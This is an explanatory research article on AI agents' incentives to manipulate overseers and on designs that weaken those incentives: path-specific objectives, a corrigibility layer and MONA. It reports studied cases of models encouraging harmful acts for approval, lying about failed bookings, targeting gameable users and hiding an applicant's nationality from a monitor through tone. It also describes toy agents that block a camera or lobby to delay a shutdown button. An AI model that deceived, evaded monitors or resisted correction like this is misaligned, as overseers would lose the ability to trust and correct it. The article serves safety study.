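# AI agents with little incentive to manipulate their overseers

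## Where an incentive to manipulate an overseer comes from

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score well on an objective. The objective is a rule for scoring outcomes, such as by counting parcels delivered, games won or thumbs-up clicks from users. An overseer is a person who can correct the agent, redirect it or shut it down. A parcel-delivery agent delivers no more parcels once it is shut down, so the overseer's beliefs and wishes affect its score. If an agent can change those beliefs and wishes, it may be able to raise its score by doing so. How much it could gain depends largely on its objective, and researchers have proposed several designs meant to keep the gain small. One of these gives the agent the objective of increasing people's power to reach their own goals.

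Most of these designs aim at some form of corrigibility. Soares et al. (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Their test case was a shutdown button, and they wanted an agent with no incentive to stop people from pressing it or to get them to press it. No proposal they examined met all their requirements. According to Nayebi (2026), corrigibility is attractive because nobody has to specify all human values first; the agent only has to stay open to correction if it goes wrong. But cooperation alone is not enough, because an agent could obey every instruction and still manipulate the overseer into giving instructions that suit it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

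Manipulation, roughly, means changing what a person believes or wants by deceiving them, bypassing their judgement or steering them towards the agent's own ends. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that existing definitions draw on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They count an effect as intended if the system can be understood as planning around it, and make no claim about whether the system has a mind. All four are hard to define. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone. They also disagree about whether any definition can separate manipulation from honest advice.

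Whether an agent can manipulate its overseer is a separate question from whether it would gain by doing so, and how much. A very persuasive chatbot may gain nothing from changing its user's opinion, while a trading program whose success depends entirely on its supervisor's opinion may have no way to influence him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive to manipulate because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on some other good-enough behaviour. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative text from the internet. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a large part of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so it is useful to know how much an agent would gain.

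### The size of the gain

The strength of an agent's incentive to manipulate its overseer is the highest score it can expect when it can manipulate, minus the highest it can expect without manipulating. The difference is never negative, because an agent that can manipulate can also choose not to.

An agent might earn 1 point a day for 100 days, but have an overseer who will stop it after day 40. The agent can try to get the overseer to let it keep running, for instance by hiding a fault. It loses 3 points by trying, and the attempt works half the time. If the agent doesn't try, it scores 40. If it tries, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 3 = 67. The strength of the incentive is the difference, 67 − 40 = 27. This equals 0.5 × 60 − 3, which is the chance of success times the points at stake, minus the points lost by trying.

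| Overseer stops the agent after day | Points at stake | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain from trying | Strength of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.9 | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 96 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose an attempt to manipulate the overseer has an even chance of working and takes 3 points from the agent either way. The agent then breaks even when 6 points are at stake. It loses points on average if less is at stake, and each point above 6 adds half a point to its expected gain.

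If the agent makes its attempt on the first morning, and an overseer who sees through it stops the agent at once, a failed attempt also loses the agent the 40 days it would otherwise have had. The expected score from trying drops to 0.5 × 100 − 3 = 47, and the gain to 7, so vigilant oversight greatly weakens the incentive in this example but doesn't remove it.

The incentive to manipulate is the gain over the agent's best honest option, which may be better than silence. Suppose the agent could make a truthful case for carrying on, which would succeed 40 per cent of the time and, like manipulation, subtract 3 from the agent's expected value. The honest agent then expects 40 + 0.4 × 60 − 3 = 61, and manipulation adds only 6. The agent therefore gains little from deceit when the facts support its case, and gains most when an informed overseer would be right to stop it.

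Giving the agent extra points for being stopped would remove its incentive to manipulate the overseer only if the amount were exactly right. If it received 60 points for being stopped on day 40, it would end with 100 either way. If it received 70, being stopped would be worth 110, and the agent would gain by making sure the overseer stopped it, which Soares et al. also wanted to avoid.

### Reading the incentive off a diagram

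In practice nobody knows the chance of success or the cost to two decimal places. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out how much one can learn without such numbers, from the structure of the situation alone. Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a chart of boxes and arrows. One kind of box stands for the agent's decision, another for the utility (the score it is trying to maximise), and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the agent facing a stop on day 40, the chart contains this chain:

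agent's message → overseer's belief → decision to stop → score

There is also an arrow straight from the message to the score, because persuading costs 3 points.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when controlling that variable is a means to a higher score. The formal definition compares the expected score under an optimal policy with the expected score if the variable alone were changed to the value it would have had under some other decision, with the original decision's other effects left as they were. The agent has the incentive if the two scores differ for every optimal policy. In the example, the best policy is to persuade, with an expected score of 67. If the overseer instead had the belief she would have held had the agent kept quiet, but the 3 points for persuading were still deducted, the expected score would be 37. The agent therefore has an instrumental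 control incentive on her belief.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this definition has a graphical test. At least one way of filling in a diagram's numbers produces an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. They applied the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a point for every click. Such a path exists because the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. The system may earn more points by showing posts that stir strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Path-specific objectives are meant to cut this path by changing what the system is rewarded for.

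The test does not measure the size of an incentive. If the stopping day moves from 40 to 99, every arrow in the diagram stays the same, although the agent no longer gains from persuasion. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The formal definition can even count an incentive that is not worth acting on. If the overseer will stop the agent after day 96, its best policy is to keep quiet and score 96. If she already held the belief that persuasion would have given her, the agent would expect to score 98. The definition therefore counts an instrumental control incentive, even though its strength is zero.

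A related quantity, the value of control, comes closer to measuring the incentive. It is how much more the agent could score if it were free to set a variable however it liked. If the agent could set the overseer's decision, it would score 100 instead of 40, a gain of 60. Manipulation that always works and takes nothing off the agent's score would gain the same amount, so 60 is an upper limit on the 27.

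An agent may thoroughly change its overseer's opinions as a side effect of doing something else. If those opinions don't affect its score, it has no incentive to change them, but they may change as much as if it had one.

### Easier preferences and convenient corrections

The most obvious incentive to manipulate an overseer comes from the overseer's power to stop the agent and so limit its score. A less obvious one arises when the agent's objective is to give people what they want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes an AI that is meant to satisfy human preferences but can also change them. One natural way to write such an objective is as a sum over possible goals, where each goal counts only if the person agrees to it. The agent then does best if the person agrees to whichever goal the agent can most easily score highly on. The essay calls a person remade to want only that goal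 an engineered fanatic.

The essay also discusses a possible way to detect this. If the designers multiply the points for one goal by ten, the new objective is equivalent to the old one for an agent with no influence over people's values, but an agent that can shape those values may now want people to have different ones. If people's final values depend sensitively on such arbitrary choices, something has gone wrong. But the agent could instead make people agree to anything it suggests. That would be useful to the agent under almost any scaling of the points, so changing the scaling would not reveal the manipulation.

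*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is the easier way to earn reward. A child who maximises reward will therefore ask the mother, but learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask already determines the career. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's actions shift, on average, which goal it ends up with.

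An agent that cannot shift its reward function on average may still have an incentive to manipulate it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward function still comes up half the time, but the agent makes the swap because losing a game of chess on purpose is far easier than winning one.

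A longer time horizon strengthens the incentive to manipulate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now rates exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 × (H − 1) over H steps by converting him. That total is 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, so the initial −100 matters little over a long horizon. Holding the system to Bob's starting preferences would avoid this result, but it would also lock in whatever he believed at the start, including any conspiracy theories.

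An agent's objective can also give it a reason to avoid correction. Suppose an agent has ten moves and is scored only on where it ends up, which can be A, B or C. After its first move, the overseer will switch it to a policy that goes to A, unless the agent uses that move to prevent the switch and remain free to go to any of the three. If the objective also distinguishes reaching A under correction from reaching it freely, there are four possible endings. Accepting the correction is the single best choice only when "A under correction" scores highest. This is true for at most a quarter of the ways to assign a given set of scores to the four endings, and the share is smaller with more end points.

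That calculation assumes the correction is fixed in advance. Real overseers choose among many corrections, and their choice depends on what they see and hear. The more options they have, the more likely it is that one suits the agent's original objective quite well. The agent then has less reason to resist correction as such and more reason to steer which correction the overseer makes. Suppose disabling the switch would leave the agent with a net 80 points, and the corrections open to the overseer would leave it with 10, 40 or 90. Left to her own judgement, she would pick the one worth 10. Persuading her to pick the one worth 90 is then 10 points better for the agent than disabling the switch. Making the switch tamper-proof is sensible, but it leaves the correction worth 10 as the agent's only alternative to persuading her, so the incentive to manipulate her rises eightfold, from 10 points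 to 80.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real systems, and only experiments can settle the question. Counting shuffles treats every ordering of the outcomes as equally likely, which no training process does. More fundamentally, reward during training adjusts a model's behaviour, but nothing guarantees that the finished model pursues reward, or anything else, as a goal. We may therefore learn little about a trained network from an argument about what the best policy would do.

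### What training on approval has produced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a language model learns when it is trained to win its users' approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round of training, the model held conversations with users played by other language models, the simulated users rated them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers updated the model on the ratings. The conversations were one or two turns long and started from 128,000 different prompts, in four kinds of setting.

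In the therapy-like setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in that weather. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful and asked for advice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' views, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had behaved well almost everywhere at the start.

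At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that the model could win a good rating from them by harmful means. The researchers then cut the gameable share in the therapy setting to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and to behave badly only with them. A low average incentive to manipulate therefore offers little protection if an agent can tell where the incentive is high. Averaged over all users, the extra reward available from manipulation had shrunk to roughly a fiftieth, but it was as large as before with users the model could recognise as gameable, and the model lost no reward by behaving well with everyone else.

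One countermeasure, mixing standard safety data into the training set (up to three quarters of the total), did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Another, having a second model veto harmful conversations before training, helped more. In the booking setting, however, the vetoes stopped the lies but the model began nudging users away from booking, which is harder to detect. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the manipulative models often looked no worse than the original. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

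These results are from 2024 and come from a model with 8 billion parameters. They have since been checked on Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion. No real people gave ratings, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase, although Bob's example suggests it would.

A less controlled test came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model; only some expert testers thought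 it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. It had made several changes at once and blamed their combination, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It still shows that training on approval from real users can go wrong in the direction the simulations suggested, and that a large company's checks can miss the problem, but it does not show deception aimed at selected users.

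In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the source of approval from a single user to an audience. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated readers would prefer to a rival's. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, though only from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell under both training methods. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what the model had learned from simulated readers also had a modest effect on people.

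These experiments partly answer the doubt about trained networks. Training on approval does turn an incentive to manipulate into manipulative behaviour, at least in small models and over short conversations. None of the experiments tested whether a model trained this way would plan a campaign against the person who can shut it down.

### The price of persuasion

How much effort an attempt takes and how likely it is to succeed depend on how good AI systems are at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, talked to either an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinion more than every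 human group did, by 8.2 points compared with ordinary members of the public, 5.9 with professional canvassers and 4.6 with elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to canvassers.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

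This means that an agent can now try to persuade its overseer with very little effort, but its incentive to manipulate has not necessarily grown as much. The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade by supplying information, and accurate claims were associated with about as much change in people's views as inaccurate ones. Easier persuasion therefore helps honest agents as well as dishonest ones, and the incentive to manipulate is how much better an agent would do by being dishonest. False claims are most useful to an agent when it has no more true ones to support its case, as would happen if its overseer had good reason to stop it.

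The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Fading protects an overseer only if she gets to reconsider, and approving a deployment or deleting a backup takes only a minute. Even a decision she can revisit may not be safe, because the agent can renew its case. Suppose the agent facing a stop on day 40 makes its case that day and, if it succeeds, has to renew it every ten days. Suppose also that it gives up 3 points each time and the renewals always work. The points it expects to give up rise from 3 to 10.5, and its gain falls from 27 to 19.5.

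Overseers differ from the people in these experiments, who were paid to discuss public policy with strangers and weren't told whether they were talking to a machine. An engineer who knows that the agent has a stake in her answer may be harder to persuade. But an agent that has worked with her for months has a lot of information about her, and it is unclear how much that helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile made them significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Designers have limited control over any of this, since the skill that makes an agent good at explaining its work also makes it good at persuasion. They have more control over the points at stake, which follow from the objective they choose.

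## Designs that leave the overseer's reactions out of the objective

Designers can weaken an agent's incentive to manipulate its overseer by leaving her reactions out of its score. Her decisions still take effect, but the agent has no reason to influence them in either direction. This property is usually called indifference.

Designers can leave the overseer's reactions out of the objective in several ways. Path-specific objectives exclude any effect an action has through the overseer's beliefs or preferences. Holtman's corrigibility layer adds back to the agent's utility exactly what it loses when people correct it. The training method MONA leaves out everything that happens after the agent's current step.

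### Scoring an action as if nobody's mind had changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One of their examples is a person's political opinions, since nobody can write down which opinions a recommendation system ought to produce, and a system that sets out to change them can do a lot of damage. The designers therefore remove any reward for changing opinions instead of trying to reward the right ones.

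To score a possible action, the designers first estimate how the delicate variable would develop if the agent took some harmless default action instead. They then calculate the total reward the action would bring if everything else responded to it while the delicate variable kept to that undisturbed course:

ordinary score of action *a* = U(*a*, Z after *a*)

path-specific score of action *a* = U(*a*, Z after the default action)

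Here U is the total reward, including reward from the agent's later actions, and Z is the delicate variable. The formal definition also subtracts the reward expected from the default action, but this is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't change which action is best.

The agent whose overseer will stop it after day 40 expects 67 points if it tries to persuade her and 40 if it keeps quiet. If the designers treat her belief as delicate and silence as the default, the agent's score is calculated as if she will stop it on day 40 whatever it tells her. Persuasion then scores 40 − 3 = 37, so the agent keeps quiet.

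Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gets it there late and earns 1 point. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river, takes the short path and scores 10. Without barging, it could score at most 1, so its incentive to barge has a strength of 9. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed, the short path scores nothing, because in the calculation the person is still standing there. Barging no longer helps, so the agent takes the long path.

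A penalty for barging would also have worked in this case, but the two methods differ if the person falls into the river for some other reason, because the path-specific agent then takes the short path. The researchers tested this by giving the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the opening, which raised its average score from 1 to 1.43. Under a scoring rule with an 11-point penalty for barging, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent that barges on purpose got −1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less desirable when the delicate variable is an overseer's attention, because an agent with no incentive to talk her into skipping an inspection still has an incentive to take advantage if she skips one of her own accord.

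This approach depends on estimating how the variable would change without the agent's influence. The most principled way is to simulate what would happen if a policy that the designers trust were in charge. A cruder way is to apply a rule for how the variable normally drifts, and the crudest is to freeze it at its present value. All three remove the incentive to manipulate the variable as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does. However, the estimate describes a situation that never occurs, and when effects run over more than one step, no experiment can fully reveal what would have happened, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on extra assumptions. They also have to observe the variable, which is difficult for beliefs, and decide which variables count as delicate, which is partly an ethical choice.

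#### Why opinions may shift anyway

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable doesn't go wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable stable and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet.

Opinions may shift even when a recommender has no incentive to shift them. Suppose a reader would click on a moderate article 60 per cent of the time and on an extreme one 70 per cent of the time, and that reading the extreme one makes her more extreme. An ordinary recommender has two incentives to show her the extreme article: she is more likely to click on it today, and reading it will make her easier to predict tomorrow. A path-specific objective removes the second incentive by giving the recommender no credit for the change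 in her views. The first incentive is still enough for it to show her the extreme article, so her views shift.

The researchers found the same problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who received good recommendations came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since winning loyalty through good service seemed fair. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the undisturbed course reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully harming accuracy. They left the change in loyalty about the same and lengthened training by less than 15 per cent.

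The drift in the simulation did not stop, however. Even random recommendations caused some, because users came to like what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they kept showing each user the same topics. An older remedy, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate. An agent that reports only what its overseer finds useful could similarly narrow her view of a project over the years, without having any incentive to do so.

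### Paying an agent for what a correction takes away

Path-specific objectives require a model of how a person's mind would have developed. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, instead deals with a single observable event, the press of a button. In his example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build either ten petrol cars or ten electric ones at each step. People prefer petrol cars at first, but after deliberating they decide against them and press a button to stop their production. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. Holtman suggests thinking of the points as profit margins and the press as a new law.

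People press the button at the end of step 6 if the agent does nothing to influence them. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one round of lobbying moves the press. This number reflects how clever the agent is, what loopholes remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist lobbying.

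Holtman computed the agent's best plan at different levels of lobbying power. With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones. With a power of 0.1, it lobbied once, and the button press came a step later. At 1.0, it delayed the press until near the end of the factory's life. At 5, it needed to lobby only once every five steps, and people never pressed the button. The agent always stops making petrol cars once people press the button, but it is still not corrigible, because it works to delay the press.

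Holtman's figures give the size of this incentive if we ignore his discount on later rewards. Without lobbying, the agent earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310 points. With a lobbying power of 5, four rounds of lobbying delay the press until after the last step, and the agent earns 21 × 20 + 4 × 18 = 492 points. The strength of the incentive is the difference, 182 points.

#### How the correction balances the two branches

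One remedy is to make electric cars more valuable after the press. Holtman tried this with a lobbying power of 0.6. At 1.5 points per car, the agent still lobbied for a later press. At 2 points it stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designers have to get the value exactly right and set it before they switch the agent on. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the choice.

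Holtman's solution, which builds on an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong, has the agent calculate the balance itself when people press the button. In the factory, the agent balances the future in which petrol production continues against the one in which it stops. After step 6 there are 19 steps left, worth 380 points with petrol cars and 190 with electric ones, so the agent receives 190 points to make up the difference. It would receive 180 if the press came one step later and 200 if the press came one step earlier. The table gives the agent's total for each plan when one round of lobbying moves the press by exactly one step.

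| What the agent earns after the press | No lobbying | Lobbying once for a later press | Lobbying once for an earlier press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per electric car | 310 | 318 | 298 |
| 2 points per electric car | 500 | 498 | 498 |
| 3 points per electric car | 690 | 678 | 698 |
| 1 point per electric car, plus the balancing payment | 500 | 498 | 498 |

With the balancing payment, the agent expects the same total from the remaining steps no matter when the press comes. Lobbying in either direction only loses the agent the 2 points it would have earned by building a car. After the press, nothing the agent does changes the payment, so it builds as many electric cars as it can.

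Soares et al. also required a corrigible agent to build only successors and helpers that obey the shutdown command, and none of the designs they examined met this requirement. Holtman says his design meets all five of their requirements and a sixth that he adds. He proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds, and that the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs don't cover what he calls hostile universes, where outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

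As a side effect, the balancing payment makes the agent plan, before the press, as if nobody will ever press the button, because its total is the same either way. Suppose that in step 5 it could give up 2 points to retool the factory and then build 11 electric cars per step after the press instead of 10. Over 19 steps this would add 19 points, but the balancing payment would shrink by the same 19, so the agent would lose 2 points overall. It therefore doesn't retool, however likely the press is, and accepts the correction without having done anything to make it go smoothly.

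The calculation also has to be accurate. If the payment valued continued petrol production at 23 points per step instead of 20, an earlier press would earn the agent 3 extra points per step, and a round of lobbying that loses 2 points would be worthwhile again. This problem does not arise in Holtman's factory because his simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, but it could arise for an agent that has to learn how its world works.

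The layer covers only the press itself. If the agent's points depended on sales, it would still gain from persuading people to buy more petrol cars. Holtman notes that agents which learn from human feedback have an incentive to manipulate people into giving them more favourable instructions, and he offers the layer to designers of such agents as an emergency stop. He also reports that one of his later papers describes an agent that provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like.

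### Rewarding one step at a time

A third way to leave out the overseer's reactions is to leave future outcomes out of the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They aimed to prevent a kind of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They focused on multi-step hacking, where at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. For example, an agent might first disable a check and later exploit the gap.

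Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action at step *i* so as to maximise the whole stream of rewards from then on:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

The factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

rᵢ (immediate reward) + rᵢ (approval)

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to her at the time.

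For the agent facing a stop on day 40, MONA would score an attempt at persuasion on the first day by the 3 points the agent would lose and by how useful the overseer thought the attempt that day. It would not count the 60 points that the agent might earn after day 40. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

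#### The three test environments

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings and gave both the same rewards at each step. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a piece of software, then the software itself. It earned two scores between 0 and 1, one for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and one for the share of those tests its software passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then software that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The comparison used ten runs of each method. The researchers had told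 the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they believe affected what it learned in subtle ways.

The loan task tested whether a model would learn to hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always predicted it. In all five runs, ordinary training produced scores that should have been impossible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468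 and expenses of $61,113, and a doubtful one for an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

The monitor probably did not teach the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still used tone instead. The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

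The third setting was a simple grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole, while an agent trained with MONA does not. The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the approval was. Looking further ahead made the agent more likely to block the camera. When approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task at all, but even with very inaccurate approval, there was a distance at which it did well without blocking the camera. The researchers have published the code for this setting.

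#### Winning approval within a step

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, because that approval is part of its score. Farquhar and colleagues say that this gives the agent an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. Suppose an overseer rates a daily report, and would give 2 points to one that admits a fault and 8 to one that hides it. The agent gains 6 points within the step by hiding the fault. MONA removes only what the agent would gain on later days from the overseer's mistaken belief.

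Most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed was of this immediate kind. MONA would have changed nothing in their one-turn conversations, because there was no later step to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot fix sycophancy. One proposed remedy is to show raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. But approval that depends on consequences can bring back the problem MONA was designed to solve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed copy of the model, the trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary.

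Approval could also come from a prediction market, which might give better forecasts than one overseer. But in the loan task, its traders might notice the hint about nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and so encourage the trick. The researchers expect it will often be best for the overseer to judge how useful an action looks without seeing what follows, as in their main experiments.

Longer steps also give the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer before she judges them. A step that is a single message limits what the agent can do, while a month of work followed by a report leaves room for a sustained effort to persuade her. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and add that this may be a severe constraint for a very capable agent.

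MONA also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. In January 2025 the researchers thought this loss of performance too great for the systems of the time, and recommended monitoring those systems more closely instead. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. MONA changes only what training rewards, so a model that had picked up a longer-term aim from elsewhere could still pursue it over many steps.

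### What an indifferent adviser is worth

Each of these designs also removes a reason to give the overseer good advice. Suppose the overseer who plans to stop the agent on day 40 is mistaken, and the agent could make a truthful case for carrying on, with an expected score of 61. A path-specific objective that treats her belief as delicate gives the truthful case the same 37 points as a dishonest one, so the agent says nothing and ends with 40. The design removes a temptation worth 6 points but gives up the 21 points that the truthful case would have gained over silence. In the car factory, an agent that knew people were about to press the button by mistake would likewise lose 2 points by telling them, because doing so would take as much effort as making a car.

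Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, turns this into a general objection. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that learn and form motives somewhat as a brain does. As part of a wider argument that manipulation has no sound definition, he considers an AI that gives people relevant information and has no stake in what they end up wanting. He rejects the idea, though he thinks it fits our intuitions well. He believes an advanced AI's most important job is to work out important truths, especially about AI risk, and explain them to people. A good explainer notices when the listener is confused and tries other approaches until she understands. An AI that doesn't care what its listener ends up believing has no reason to make this effort, and he doubts that it could explain anything new and unintuitive.

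The objection applies most directly to path-specific objectives, if the designers treat all the overseer's beliefs as delicate. It applies less to Holtman's layer, which makes the agent indifferent only to the correction, so the agent can still care about being understood on other subjects. A MONA agent has a reason to explain things, since a clear explanation may win approval. But the overseer can judge only whether an explanation seems clear to her, and a smooth one that leaves her confused may win as much approval as a good one. The agent also has no reason to use today's lesson to prepare her for a harder one next week, unless she can already see the point of doing so.

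#### Aiming at understanding and leaving the conclusion alone

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests having the AI optimise for people fully understanding its evidence and arguments, but not for what they conclude. If people understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a prior belief or bias, the AI would not try to overcome that belief or bias.

Having the AI aim for understanding instead of agreement answers much of the objection. Suppose an AI has two drafts of a warning. Readers of the first can answer nine out of ten questions about the evidence, and half of them accept the warning. Readers of the second can answer only six, but 80 per cent accept it. An AI that aims for agreement picks the second draft, and one that doesn't care what readers believe has no reason to prefer either. An AI that aims for understanding picks the first, and has a reason to improve it until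 readers can answer all ten. Another commenter points out that a believer in a conspiracy theory can be just as sincere and persistent as Byrnes's nerd. An AI that aims for understanding would also do less damage if it were wrong, because people are better off understanding a false theory than believing it.

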